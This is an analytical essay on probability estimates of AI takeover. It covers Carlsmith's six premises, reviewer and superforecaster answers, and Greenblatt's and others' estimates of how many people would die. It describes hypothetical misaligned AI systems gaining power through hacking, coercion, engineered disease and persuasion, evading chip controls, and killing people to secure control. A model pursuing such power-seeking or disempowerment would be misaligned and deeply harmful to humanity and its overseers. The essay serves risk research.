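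This number, like the earlier ones, combines extinction and disempowerment. In the same passage he writes of "the extinction or full-scale disempowerment of humanity", so the destruction of the species' entire future does not necessarily mean that everyone dies.

### Why the 5.4 percent has no split

The fifth premise is true if nearly all of humanity permanently loses power, whether or not humans go extinct. Carlsmith lists eleven factors that could help a misaligned system gain power, including hacking, money, control of automated factories, hired or coerced human labour, political influence and new technology. Only the last of the eleven, destructive capacity, centres on mass harm, and he names "widespread destruction, coercion, and even extinction" there as one salient route to disempowerment.

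An AI could take this route because people were in its way, even if it did not hate them. It would have some advantages in a war, since engineered diseases would not affect it, it could keep copies of itself in many places, and its enemies might find no "return address" to retaliate against.

The same discussion also gives reasons humans might survive. A system might rely mostly on peaceful means. Developers might also train away the worst behaviour, such as directly harming people, without removing the tendency to seek power. Such an AI could keep gaining control until humans had none, without hurting anyone.

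Carlsmith does not estimate the probability of each of these routes, and his report contains no other basis for dividing the 5.4 percent between extinction and disempowerment with survivors.

The premise also excludes some futures that a less strict forecaster might include. Carlsmith imagined cases in which people share power with a misaligned system because they cannot remove it without doing too much damage, perhaps because destroying all its copies would require shutting down the internet. He did not count this as disempowerment, since humanity would have lost a great deal but not everything. He doubted that such an arrangement would last, because a system with long-term goals would have reason and opportunity to keep extending its power.

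### Would it be a catastrophe if people survived?

Carlsmith gave the sixth premise 95 percent and said he hadn't thought about it very much. His reasoning depends on his definition of a catastrophe as a drastic fall in the value of the paths civilisation could realistically take. After a permanent disempowerment, the objectives of AI systems determine which path civilisation takes. If those objectives are bad or worthless, most of the future's value is lost, and the survivors' comfort may make up for very little of it.

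The argument therefore depends on the assumption that misaligned systems would make poor use of the future. Carlsmith considers several reasons to doubt that. One is that all sufficiently intelligent minds might converge on similar objectives, perhaps because those objectives are objectively right. He rejects this explanation for convergence, using the example of an AI programmed to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent would not lead it to see that it ought to win, or that it ought to reduce poverty instead. Intelligent agents might also converge because cooperation benefits them, which he finds harder to assess. But he thinks it unwise to count on this when the AI systems are far more powerful than the people they would be cooperating with, and he sees the atrocities that intelligent humans have committed as another reason for concern.

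He briefly mentions other grounds for optimism. The AI systems might be conscious and enjoy their existence, they might get what they want in a way that has value of its own, or they might be partly aligned with human values.

Carlsmith gives partial alignment less attention than it deserves, especially in futures where people survive. A system can be misaligned in a small way, as in Thorstad's example of one that places slightly too much value on humans drinking green tea. A system that shared most human values might still take control without permission and then build a fairly good world. If Christiano is right that human survival depends mainly on whether AI systems care a little about people, survival would be some evidence of partial alignment, because partly aligned systems would be more common in futures where people survive than in futures where they don't.

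Two considerations count against this. First, leaving people alive requires caring about them much less than giving them a good future does. Second, by the time the sixth premise applies, misaligned systems have done enormous damage and nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power against its will, which one would not expect from rulers with good values. The second consideration is not decisive, because the systems that did the damage may not be the ones that end up in charge.

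The 95 percent is also an average over futures with and without survivors, and it may hide much less confidence about the former. Suppose that extinction always counts as a catastrophe, so that all of Carlsmith's doubt falls on futures in which people live. If a share *s* of disempowerments leaves survivors, then

P(catastrophe given disempowerment with survivors) = 1 − 0.05 / *s*

Readers can't simply apply Carlsmith's 95 percent chance that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe to the futures that people survive. If every human extinction counts as a catastrophe and half of disempowerments leave survivors, the chance of catastrophe in those surviving futures is 90 percent. If only a tenth leave survivors, it is 50 percent. Carlsmith might not accept that every extinction is a catastrophe, since conscious and happy AI systems could make a future valuable even with no humans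 in it.

Carlsmith stresses that his concern is unintended disempowerment. He does not think humans have a deep right to rule over AI systems, some of which may deserve moral concern and even political rights, and he thinks sharing power with them may turn out to be right. He wants people to make that choice knowingly, if they make it at all, once they are mature enough to understand the stakes. This explains why an accidental loss of control is likely to go badly, since nobody will have chosen the resulting future for its merits. It is a weaker reason to call that future a catastrophe if it happened to go well. People would have a serious complaint against rulers who imposed an excellent world on them, but by Carlsmith's definition the value of the future would not have collapsed. Someone who thinks self-government is itself a large part of what makes a future good has a stronger reason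 than any he offers to accept the premise that disempowerment would be a catastrophe.

Philosophers have denied the premise for other reasons, which Thorstad lists but does not defend. Most of these concern extinction and work differently if people survive. Some hold that creating additional happy people does not make the world better, so a future without them is no great loss. On that view extinction is much less bad, but if people survived, how the AI systems treated them and their descendants would still matter. Others argue that human extinction might spare our descendants from suffering, but this argument does not apply if those descendants are born under AI rule. The suggestion that wiser and more numerous successors might replace us applies equally whether or not people survive, and it comes closest to Carlsmith's own doubts.

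If these objections persuaded a reader to assign the sixth premise a probability of 50 percent, the estimate of existential catastrophe would fall to 2.7 percent, while the estimate of permanent disempowerment would stay at 5.4 percent.

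## Reviewers and superforecasters answer Carlsmith's six questions

Specialists and superforecasters have also put probabilities on the six premises. Open Philanthropy first asked specialists, mostly philosophers and AI researchers, to review a draft of the report. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) collects twelve of their reviews, and Carlsmith later added results from 21 superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate forecasts. Neither group was asked how many people would survive a permanent disempowerment, but their answers to the sixth premise put some limits on the number.

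### The superforecasters' numbers

Good Judgment, a company that produces forecasts by superforecasters, ran the second exercise under a $231,000 contract from Open Philanthropy. The FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took over the cost after FTX collapsed. Open Philanthropy therefore paid for a test of its own employee's argument, though the superforecasters' overall estimate was well below Carlsmith's.

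The superforecasters answered nearly the same questionnaire as the specialists in the first part of the project, and in the second they forecast when AGI would arrive and whether humanity would lose control of it. The 21 forecasters, ten of them AI experts, first answered the questionnaire individually in September 2022. Good Judgment then posted the questions on a platform where they could challenge one another and revise their answers, and other superforecasters joined them. The final medians come from the last updates, in May 2023.

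| Premise, each assuming the ones before it | Carlsmith | Superforecasters alone, 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Failures costing over $1 trillion | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
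| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Total, as stated directly | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much less worried about the last three. Multiplying the final medians gives

P(failures costing over $1 trillion) = 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.58 × 0.25 ≈ 10 percent

P(permanent disempowerment) = 0.104 × 0.05 ≈ 0.5 percent

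P(existential catastrophe) = 0.0052 × 0.40 ≈ 0.2 percent

Carlsmith's own figures give about a 14 percent chance of the trillion-dollar failures, close to the superforecasters' estimate. But he thought two in five such disasters would end in the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone, while the superforecasters thought one in twenty would.

### Why the total is not the product

The superforecasters directly estimated the total probability of catastrophe at 1 percent, about five times the product of their medians. This is also higher than the 0.5 percent for disempowerment, even though a catastrophe of this kind requires disempowerment by definition.

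This can happen even if every individual is consistent. The median answer to each question may come from a different person, so the product of the medians may combine answers that no one person gave. Suppose one forecaster answers two questions with 90 and 20 percent, a second with 20 and 90 percent, and a third with 10 and 10 percent. Multiplying each forecaster's answers gives 18, 18 and 1 percent, with a median of 18 percent. But the median answer to each question is 20 percent, and multiplying those medians gives only 4 percent.

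Multiplying medians can also give too high a total. The medians from September 2022 multiply to 0.9 percent, three times the median total that the same people stated.

A few forecasters contradicted themselves. One AI expert gave a total of 15 percent, but their individual answers multiply to 4 percent for disempowerment and 0.4 percent for existential catastrophe. Another forecaster gave the total as "20% or around 0".

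One can also work backwards from the probability of catastrophe. If that is 1 percent, and 40 percent of disempowerments are catastrophes, the probability of disempowerment is 2.5 percent. The group's medians therefore imply a probability of permanent disempowerment by 2070 of about 0.5 to 2.5 percent, depending on which ones one uses, compared with Carlsmith's 5.4 percent.

In the second part of the project, the superforecasters estimated a 12 percent chance that AGI will exist by 2043, 40 percent by 2070 and 60 percent by 2100. Assuming AGI exists by 2070, they estimated a 6 percent chance that loss of control over it would lead to an existential catastrophe by 2200. The question counted both human extinction and a drastic loss of humanity's future potential as existential catastrophes, so this estimate doesn't separate the two either.

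The 6 percent is much higher than the superforecasters' answer about Carlsmith's scenario. Dividing their 1 percent total by their 80 percent for feasibility gives a little over 1 percent for catastrophe if APS systems become feasible. But the 6 percent covers another 130 years and any route by which people lose control of AGI. It is also conditional on AGI existing, which is probably a higher bar than Carlsmith's, since an APS system need only beat the best humans at some powerful set of tasks. Carlsmith accepted that 80 percent for APS systems and 40 percent for AGI by the same year were technically compatible, but he wondered whether the difference in definitions justified such a large gap.

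### Would a disaster grow into disempowerment?

The superforecasters' first answers to the fifth premise ranged from 0 to 70 percent, with the middle half between 1 and 29 percent. The median fell from 13.5 to 5 percent by the final round. Persuasion may explain some of the drop, but new forecasters had also joined, so the two medians don't cover the same group.

The specialists disagreed at least as widely. Those in the table are the philosophers Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace, and five people who have worked on AI or its risks: Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ben Garfinkel, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Neel Nanda.

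| Reviewer | Disempowerment, given the earlier premises | Catastrophe, given disempowerment | Total by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 75% | No answer | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

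Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, explained why he expected people to correct a misaligned system before it took over completely. He argued that the world already contains powerful agents whose aims conflict with those of others, such as Amazon and China, and that competition keeps them in check. China has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second largest military. A misaligned AI would likewise have to contend with other AI systems, including some specialised in defending against hacking. If it caused havoc, governments could intercept shipments of computer chips or fire missiles at its data centres.

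He saw two ways this might fail. One system might improve so suddenly that nothing else could match it. Or many systems might behave well for years while people gradually handed them control, and then turn on those people together. He thought the second implausible because it would have to include rival countries' military AI systems, which would have been built to fight each other.

Carlsmith replied that people could lose control even if AI systems never stopped competing. He imagined a world dominated by powerful systems that each try to maximise clicks on a different website. The systems could check each other, but humans and their institutions could no longer compete with any of them. The systems would not have to conspire either. If nobody knew how to align such systems, everyone who built one would build a misaligned one.

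He also doubted that control over chips would hold. Training takes far more computing power than running a finished system, so a trained system could be dangerous with a small share of the world's supply. It might also buy or steal more, or persuade people to provide it. Aschenbrenner hoped that a frightening but containable failure would lead to a moratorium while people used narrower AI to solve alignment. Carlsmith suspected that few systems would be dangerous enough to prompt a global moratorium yet too weak to win.

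Carlsmith called most of Aschenbrenner's defences temporary fixes, which would fail as AI systems grew more capable unless developers learned to align systems that could compete with the misaligned ones. But the fixes might last until developers learned to do this, in which case the fifth premise would be false. Aschenbrenner's examples, China and Amazon, are also made up of people and depend on them, so their record is weak evidence about rivals much more capable than any human organisation.

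Thorstad gave the fifth premise 0.5 percent and was sceptical of permanent disempowerment in particular. His later paper on instrumental convergence supports his doubts about severity by noting that very few people seek total and permanent control over humanity, partly because it doesn't appeal to them. Carlsmith's fifth premise requires power-seeking on that scale, at least from all the systems taken together, though human tastes may be a poor guide to those of AI systems.

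At the other extreme, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares answered the three-premise version of the argument in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He gave a 95 percent probability that misaligned systems, once in use, would disempower humans to a catastrophic degree. He had in mind an overwhelmingly powerful system, which might release nanomachines that spread unnoticed into everyone's bloodstream and then kill everyone at once. Carlsmith replied that such takeovers are harder to imagine if a system has no nanotechnology, biotechnology or almost unlimited hacking and must rely on, for example, persuasion or economic productivity.

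They were arguing about how easily an AI could win, but its methods also affect who survives. The nanomachines would kill everyone, whereas an AI could gain power through persuasion and trade without killing anyone in the process.

### Would it be a catastrophe?

The superforecasters' first answers to the sixth premise fell into two clusters. Of the twenty who gave a single number, seven said 20 percent or less and nine said 95 percent or more. The median was 20 percent among the AI experts and 96.5 percent among the others. If the later answers were similarly divided, few people gave answers near the final median of 40 percent, and a handful of new forecasters or changed answers could have moved that median a long way.

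This premise gives the best evidence in the whole exercise about survivors. Anyone who regards human extinction as an existential catastrophe cannot think that extinction follows from a larger share of disempowerments than catastrophe does:

P(extinction given disempowerment) ≤ P(catastrophe given disempowerment)

If all the superforecasters regarded extinction that way, then at least half of them thought that people would survive 60 percent or more of permanent disempowerments. The same reasoning gives minimums of 50 percent for Aschenbrenner, 20 percent for Tarsney and 5 percent for Carlsmith. These are only minimums because someone who answered 98 percent might expect everyone to die, or might expect everyone to live and still consider the loss of control a disaster.

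The inference also depends on people having understood the question, and some probably did not. One superforecaster gave 5 percent for disempowerment, 6 percent for catastrophe and 5 percent for the total. If each answer were conditional on the earlier premises, the total should be the product of that forecaster's six answers, which is less than 0.01 percent. The numbers make more sense if the forecaster estimated each event's probability from today's standpoint. Carlsmith flagged one anonymous specialist's answer, far below 0.1 percent, as a possible misreading of the same kind. If several superforecasters made this mistake, the true median is above 40 percent and the minimum for survivors is below 60 percent.

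Two of the specialists gave reasons that don't rest on a misreading. Aschenbrenner thought that systems that escaped correction would probably be only subtly misaligned, presumably because people would notice the flagrant cases, and that the systems' values might even be better than ours. Tarsney thought it plausible that humans should have given these systems power but had failed to. His estimates imply a 4.4 percent chance of permanent disempowerment and a 3.5 percent chance of existential catastrophe, which leaves about a 1 percent chance that humanity permanently loses control without an existential catastrophe.

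Thorstad, by contrast, gave the sixth premise 98 percent, the same as Kokotajlo, although Kokotajlo's overall probability is about three million times his. In his later paper, Thorstad lists ways to deny the premise, but these evidently had little influence on his estimate when he wrote his review.

Carlsmith was not inclined to defer to the superforecasters here, because he considered the sixth premise largely a matter of philosophy and ethics. A good record of predicting elections or wars does not qualify anyone to say how bad it is for humanity to lose control of its future. This is a fair reply to a forecaster who expects the same future as Carlsmith but considers it less bad, though it is weaker against Aschenbrenner, who was predicting what values the uncorrected systems would have, which is a factual question. A superforecaster's 40 percent could reflect either kind of disagreement.

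The overall result changed Carlsmith's mind somewhat, but not a lot. The written reviews hadn't persuaded him, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people worry less than he does. He was also unsure how far to trust superforecasters on distant events, where their record is less proven. Still, he reasoned that if high estimates from them would have made him more worried, low ones should make him a little less worried.

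In a separate tournament, superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, and both groups underestimated AI progress. Faster progress mainly affects the first two premises, to which Good Judgment's forecasters had already given high probabilities. Setting both to 100 percent would raise the probability of permanent disempowerment implied by the forecasters' answers only from 0.5 to 0.7 percent.

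### Does a chain of premises lower the answer?

Soares and Lifland both thought that Carlsmith's format pushed people towards low totals. They objected to the probabilities people assign, not to multiplying them. Soares called the problem the multi-stage fallacy. People who divide an event into steps may not fully assume, when they estimate a later step, that the earlier ones have happened, and they may forget other routes to the same event. They also tend to avoid probabilities near 100 percent because these feel overconfident. Someone who never goes above 80 percent on any of six steps cannot reach a total above about 26 percent.

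Soares gave the three premises 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent. That seemed slightly low to him, partly because of this fallacy and partly because some catastrophes would not fit the premises, such as one caused by a system that nobody meant to deploy. Most of his hope came from the possibility that advanced AI would take longer than he expected. He thought survival required many things to go right, so the argument for survival should be the one with many steps.

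Lifland objected that the premises lead readers to ask whether a particular system will disempower humanity. He preferred to ask how likely the world is to reach a stable state in which nobody deploys such a system, much as a board-game player thinks about which positions would win. New developers keep arriving, so a world that has avoided disaster so far may still be far from safe, which might justify very high probabilities for some premises. His own probabilities for the premises multiply to 30 percent, and he put the probability of any AI-caused existential catastrophe at 35 to 40 percent.

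Carlsmith agreed that a state in which no one deploys such systems matters, and that his report could have stressed it more. But he thought a forecast of whether humanity reaches a good future would have to cover much else, including human misuse of AI and dangers unrelated to AI. Lifland answered that even someone concerned only with obvious catastrophes needs to know which states would be stable enough to prevent them. Carlsmith's three-premise version gave a matching total, but this is limited reassurance that the number of steps didn't skew his estimate, because he already knew the longer version's answer when he chose the three numbers.

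Good Judgment's questionnaire also asked forecasters whether the product of their answers differed from the total they would have given directly. The September 2022 answers are inconclusive. For 13 of the 21 superforecasters, the stated total is almost exactly the product of their six answers, so it is not an independent check on the chain. Four others gave answers too vague or too mixed to compare. Of the remaining four, three stated a total above their product, as Soares and Lifland would expect, and one stated a total of 12 percent, below a product of 16 percent.

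## Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of how many people die after an AI takeover

In 2025 notes for Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, Ryan Greenblatt estimated how many people would die if misaligned AI systems took over. Carlsmith and the people who answered his questions had given probabilities for permanent disempowerment, but had not estimated how many people would survive it. Greenblatt guessed that a takeover would kill about half of everyone now alive on average, and that humanity would go extinct in about a quarter of takeovers. His guesses imply that, after a takeover, disempowerment with survivors is about three times as likely as extinction.

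Greenblatt called the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. He first wrote them because he expected many more deaths than someone else did, and published them while others were arguing that a takeover would kill everyone. When a discussion forum featured the notes prominently, he found it somewhat sad that there was nothing better to highlight.

### What Greenblatt counts

Greenblatt's definition of takeover excludes AI systems that gain power through bargains they largely keep, but Carlsmith's definition of disempowerment can include them. Such systems would presumably kill fewer people than ones that use force or deceit, so multiplying Carlsmith's 5.4 percent by Greenblatt's 25 percent would probably overstate the risk of extinction.

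Greenblatt allows 300 years for extinction, but he later explained that he imagined most of the deaths happening within a few years. His estimate that half of people die on average covers only people alive today.

Greenblatt counts uploading (running a digital copy of a person's brain on a computer) as death unless the person agrees to it or would accept it on reflection. He doesn't estimate how well survivors would live, but adds that some people might suffer something worse than death.

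### Death through industrial expansion

An AI with all the power and large ambitions would probably expand industry as fast as it could. The expansion might boil the oceans, strip the biosphere for energy and materials, or take the whole Earth apart. Greenblatt thinks everyone would die if the AI had no reason to keep people alive, but that keeping them alive would take only a tiny share of its resources.

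Keeping people alive would set an AI back mainly by delaying its expansion. The AI could expand at full speed until it was able to build shelters, then pause while it moved people into them. Greenblatt thinks this would take less than a year and probably less than a month. Because the universe is expanding, some galaxies that the AI could reach if it left today will be out of reach if it leaves later. But a month is very little compared with the billions of years available for settling the rest, and he estimates that the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually use. Leaving the Earth habitable would take longer, though still probably less than a year, and would also lose the AI about a billionth or less. Keeping people only as uploads might lose it a trillionth. After that, housing people would take almost no resources. Even giving humanity a whole star a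 few decades later would be a far smaller loss to a patient AI than the initial delay.

Christiano had reached a similar figure in his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, guessing that killing humanity would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. He put a trillionth of humanity's own resources at about $100 a year, far less than people collectively spend on preserving the environment or on honouring gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

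Even if keeping humans alive takes few resources, the AI needs some reason to do it, and Greenblatt proposes two. The AI might care slightly about humans, perhaps because of something it picked up in training, or it might not care at all but expect a reward from someone who does. An AI spreading through space could meet aliens willing to trade for living humans. It might also engage in acausal trade, a bargain between parties who can never communicate, in which each does what the other wants because it predicts that the other will do likewise. The other party could be a civilisation too far away to contact, or people in a parallel world who aligned their AI. An AI might also suspect that it is living in a simulation whose makers will reward it for treating humans kindly.

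Greenblatt thinks it 85 percent likely that at least a small motive of one kind or the other exists. He gives 20 percent to the possibility that it isn't enough. The AI might be so impatient that a month's delay costs it more than a millionth of what it values. Several AI systems might be racing each other, so that any one that stopped to save people would lose a large share of the resources. Or the AI might simply never get around to it, much as human organisations rarely act on priorities that are both tiny and unrelated to their other work. This gives

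P(a motive exists and is enough) = 0.85 × 0.80 = 68 percent

He raises the result slightly because he sees perhaps a 30 percent chance that the AI has a large motive, worth over a thousandth of its resources, which would overcome most of these obstacles. Some AI systems might also not want to expand quickly. He ends up with a 25 percent chance that expansion kills a high share of people, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone. On average, he expects expansion to kill about 30 percent of people. Half of that average comes from extinction, and the rest is split about equally between takeovers in which expansion kills a high share of people but not everyone and takeovers in which it kills a smaller share.

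### Killing people on purpose, or in order to win

A tiny motive to spare people protects them much less from the other two causes of death, because the AI would have to give up something it wants or accept a lower chance of taking over.

One of these causes is an AI that actively wants to kill people or do something to them that amounts to killing them. Because training constantly involves humans, an AI might end up with strange preferences about them. Another party might also reward the AI for carrying out a threat against humanity. Greenblatt thinks neither is likely. An AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of the people alive now. He gives an 8 percent chance that such motives cause many deaths and a 4 percent chance that they cause extinction.

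The other cause is the takeover itself. If expansion does not wipe people out, Greenblatt guesses that the takeover kills 25 percent of them on average, with a 5 percent chance of extinction. His estimate includes deaths from failed attempts along the way and from killings by an AI that already has most of the power and kills to secure its position. Weaker AI systems would have to kill more people to be confident of winning. More rogue systems would also make it more likely that at least one of them gained from, say, releasing a pandemic. But an AI might need human allies for a while and avoid killing people in order to keep them.

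Greenblatt's figure is fairly low partly because human coups usually kill only a small fraction of a country's people. Several commenters on the Redwood Research notes rejected the comparison, arguing that coup leaders spare people because they want subjects to rule, and an AI would have no use for subjects. Greenblatt replied that rulers who live off mineral wealth don't need many citizens either, and that bloodshed is often bad strategy. He cited *AI 2027*, a published scenario in which AI systems gradually build up power. In that scenario, killing many people early would only have risked a stronger response, and by the end killing them hardly affected the AIs' chances.

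The coup record is still weak evidence, because a coup depends on soldiers and officials who might refuse to carry out a massacre, whereas an AI with enough robots would not need their consent. The strategic argument doesn't depend on that record, but it applies mainly to an AI that can safely wait. One reader feared that rival AI systems could not safely wait, and that one of them would start a nuclear war by hacking or by faking orders. Greenblatt thought that even a large nuclear exchange would probably kill less than a quarter of humanity.

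### How the numbers combine

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider death toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die on average |
| AI that wants people dead | 4% | Many people die in 8% of takeovers |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

Humanity avoids extinction only if it survives all three. Treating them as independent,

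P(extinction given takeover) = 1 − (0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95) ≈ 22 percent

Greenblatt gives about 25 percent and doesn't show how he got there. Simply adding the three chances gives 24 percent, and his inputs are much too rough for the difference to matter. He then estimates that in the 75 percent of takeovers without extinction, an average of 35 percent of people die:

Expected fatalities = 25 percent + (0.75 × 35 percent) ≈ 51 percent

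The 35 percent is consistent with his other figures. When expansion doesn't kill everyone, it kills about 16 percent of people on average (14 ÷ 85). When the takeover doesn't kill everyone, it kills about 21 percent (20 ÷ 95). If the two death rates are independent, together they kill about 34 percent, and deliberate killing adds a little more.

So when humanity survives a takeover, about 65 percent of the people now alive survive on average, or more than five billion. The average covers futures ranging from nearly everyone living to a few thousand people remaining in a shelter on a ruined planet. Greenblatt's expected death toll is close to what Christiano's even split between deadly and survivable takeovers would suggest, though Christiano counted only deaths within ten years of powerful AI.

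Greenblatt has changed his estimates several times. Before he wrote the Redwood Research notes, he commented on *But why would the AI kill us?* that a takeover had a 50 percent chance of killing over 99 percent of people. He thought two thirds of those cases would be complete extinction, which implies about a 33 percent chance of extinction given a takeover. He later cut the 50 percent to about 20. After the debate over the notes, he raised his estimate of the chance that expansion would kill more than half of humanity from 25 percent to perhaps 35 percent, and of the chance that it would lead to something effectively like extinction from 15 percent to 25 percent. He attributed much of the change to uncertainty about what should count as extinction. Replacing 15 percent with 25 percent in the formula gives an overall chance of extinction of about 32 percent, although Greenblatt did not publish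 a new total.

### How likely is any motive to spare people?

The estimate depends most on the 85 percent chance that the AI has some motive to spare humans. A reader of the Redwood Research notes broadly accepted the argument but put that chance at no more than 10 to 15 percent. The reader gave 1 percent to an AI that cares about people, 1 percent to trade with humans in parallel worlds, and 5 to 10 percent to trade with aliens. If everyone dies whenever the AI has no such motive, as Greenblatt believes, and his other figures stay the same, then 86 to 91 percent of takeovers end in extinction.

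The reader argued that people would have to get a lot right about alignment before an AI cared about humans in a lasting way, and that getting that much right would prevent a takeover. In the forum discussion, another participant made a similar point by asking Greenblatt why, if AI systems tend to pick up a little care for humans by default, developers couldn't solve alignment just by amplifying it. However, an AI could spend a billionth of its resources on people and still take control and everything else, which is the sort of future Greenblatt has in mind. Developers might also fail to amplify a motive they couldn't find or measure inside the system.

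Christiano has defended the idea that AI systems might care slightly about humans by pointing to humans themselves, the one intelligent species we can examine. Humans spend more than a millionth of their resources on creatures too weak to demand anything, although they evolved without anyone trying to make them kind. Developers do train AI systems to imitate humans and to appear kind, so he thinks it would be strange to be confident that such systems care a million times less than people do. He grants some force to the counterargument that evolution shaped humans before they were clever enough to reason their way out of kindness, whereas developers keep training AI systems as they become more intelligent. One example cannot show how common kindness is among minds in general, but it makes it harder to defend near-certainty that an AI would have none.

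Greenblatt relied more on trade than on care, guessing that trade made up perhaps 60 percent of his case. He later put the chance that an AI cares enough to spend one part in ten billion of its resources on human survival at about 35 percent. He put the chance that trade would give it enough reason at 75 percent, provided that the AI cares about such bargains and nobody offers more for something else. If the two motives were independent, the chance of at least one would be 84 percent, which is close to his original figure. But the 75 percent is conditional, and Greenblatt agreed that the motives are correlated, so his later numbers must imply a lower chance. Someone who accepted his 35 percent for care but gave trade no weight would have to put the chance of extinction given takeover at about 68 percent.

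One participant objected that buyers would want different things, and that some aliens might prefer a frozen specimen to a living civilisation. The participant added that a stored scan would appeal to more of them than living people would, since an AI with the scan could rebuild the people later. Greenblatt thought that anyone who paid to save humans would probably be trying to respect their wishes, and that keeping bodies alive was not much more expensive. He agreed that an upload that never runs is as good as dead, and said that counting every upload without informed consent as a death would not change his numbers much.

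### Is a small motive enough?

Another objection is that humans would not be saved even if the AI cared about them slightly. One reader pointed out that a billionth of the reachable universe may be an entire galaxy. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI that slightly preferred a world with humans might always find something better to do with the galaxy.

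Greenblatt answered that by slight care he meant an agent's willingness to give a small fraction of whatever it has to some purpose, however rich it becomes. Some preferences instead lose out whenever a better use of the resources turns up. Even people who try to do as much good as possible, he said, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. His numbers depend on AIs having this willingness, and he conceded that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would not have it. The reader still thought this was a natural description of humans but a poor one of systems produced by reinforcement learning.

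In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a related point by imagining an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap so that sunlight still reached the Earth would reduce the energy the AI collects by about 0.45 billionths. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Yudkowsky argues that the AI wouldn't leave the gap just because the loss is so small, as Arnault wouldn't send you $77 just because he can afford it.

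This agrees closely with Greenblatt's view of how small a share of its resources an AI would need to keep people alive, and it is a good answer to anyone who thinks that the small share alone will save us. It doesn't show that an AI with some concern for people would refuse to use that share. Arnault has good reason to turn down strangers, because giving $77 to each of eight billion people would cost more than three times his fortune. He might well pay $77 once if it would keep all of them alive. The comparison is more worrying if the AI also cares equally about a very long list of things. One reader of the notes observed that an AI that cared about whales and chimpanzees as much as humans would need more resources, since it would have to preserve whole ecosystems.

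### The view that everyone dies

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an online supplement, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they explain that they did not mean the title as a statement of complete certainty. They compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might conceivably save the friend. They still think AI is overwhelmingly more likely to kill everyone than to keep people alive, because they expect it to consume the Earth for resources in pursuit of some other end.

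Their fullest reply to the hope that an AI would care slightly about people is *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*. They doubt that an AI would pick up preferences from whatever it came across in training, or that such a preference would last once the AI began to modify itself. Even if one did last, they argue, the AI's other preferences would distort it. People who want to preserve nature would still get rid of mosquitoes that kill children if they could, and an AI that wanted to preserve people would probably want to change them too.

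An AI could interpret even "free people getting what they want" in many ways. It might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might satisfy people's spite as readily as their love, or hold them for ever to the values of the 2020s. It might put their digitised minds in a simulated world, where the first to master the environment could become a permanent dictator. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as examples and expect the real outcome to be stranger. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* they also argue that it would be horrible for people if an AI found them fascinating or kept them as relics.

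In most of these examples, people are alive, at least at first. The examples therefore support the claim that an AI's slight care for people would not give them a good future more than they support the claim that everyone would die. Greenblatt already accepts that the future would probably be much worse after a takeover. The examples are relevant to his estimate of deaths mainly when the AI changes people into something unrecognisable, which he also counts as death. He gave only an 8 percent chance that an AI would actively want to do such things to many people, and someone persuaded by Yudkowsky and Soares would raise that number.

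Soares also replied to Greenblatt directly, welcoming their agreement that a rogue superintelligence would ruin the future for good and leave humans, at best, something like zoo animals. He thought Greenblatt put far too much probability on trade, and he expected most versions of it to involve something ordinary people would call death, such as an AI that destroys people and sells stored copies of them to aliens. They therefore disagree partly about whether the sale of copies counts as survival. Soares was happy to acknowledge this possibility but didn't think explanations of the basic danger needed a caveat about it.

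A critical review in Lawfare called the book's thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, and what happens before anyone builds a superhuman AI. These questions mostly concern whether a takeover will occur. Settling all three in the book's favour would still leave open whether the AI would keep anyone alive.

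### Few deaths or nearly total death

John Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt in 2026, argued that superintelligent AI would probably kill either very few people or nearly all of them. He reasoned that people would fight back if the oceans began to boil, and that either they would defeat the AI or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. In his view, billions could die as a side effect while the rest survived only if the AI cared enough about people to choose a gentle takeover but too little to mind the deaths.

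Levin also compares humanity to a patient whose body copes with an illness until it suddenly can't. Armies, hospitals and power grids can hold deaths down for a long time, but once they fail, there may be nothing to prevent total extermination. Levin draws another comparison with airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles produces a crash that about half the passengers survive.

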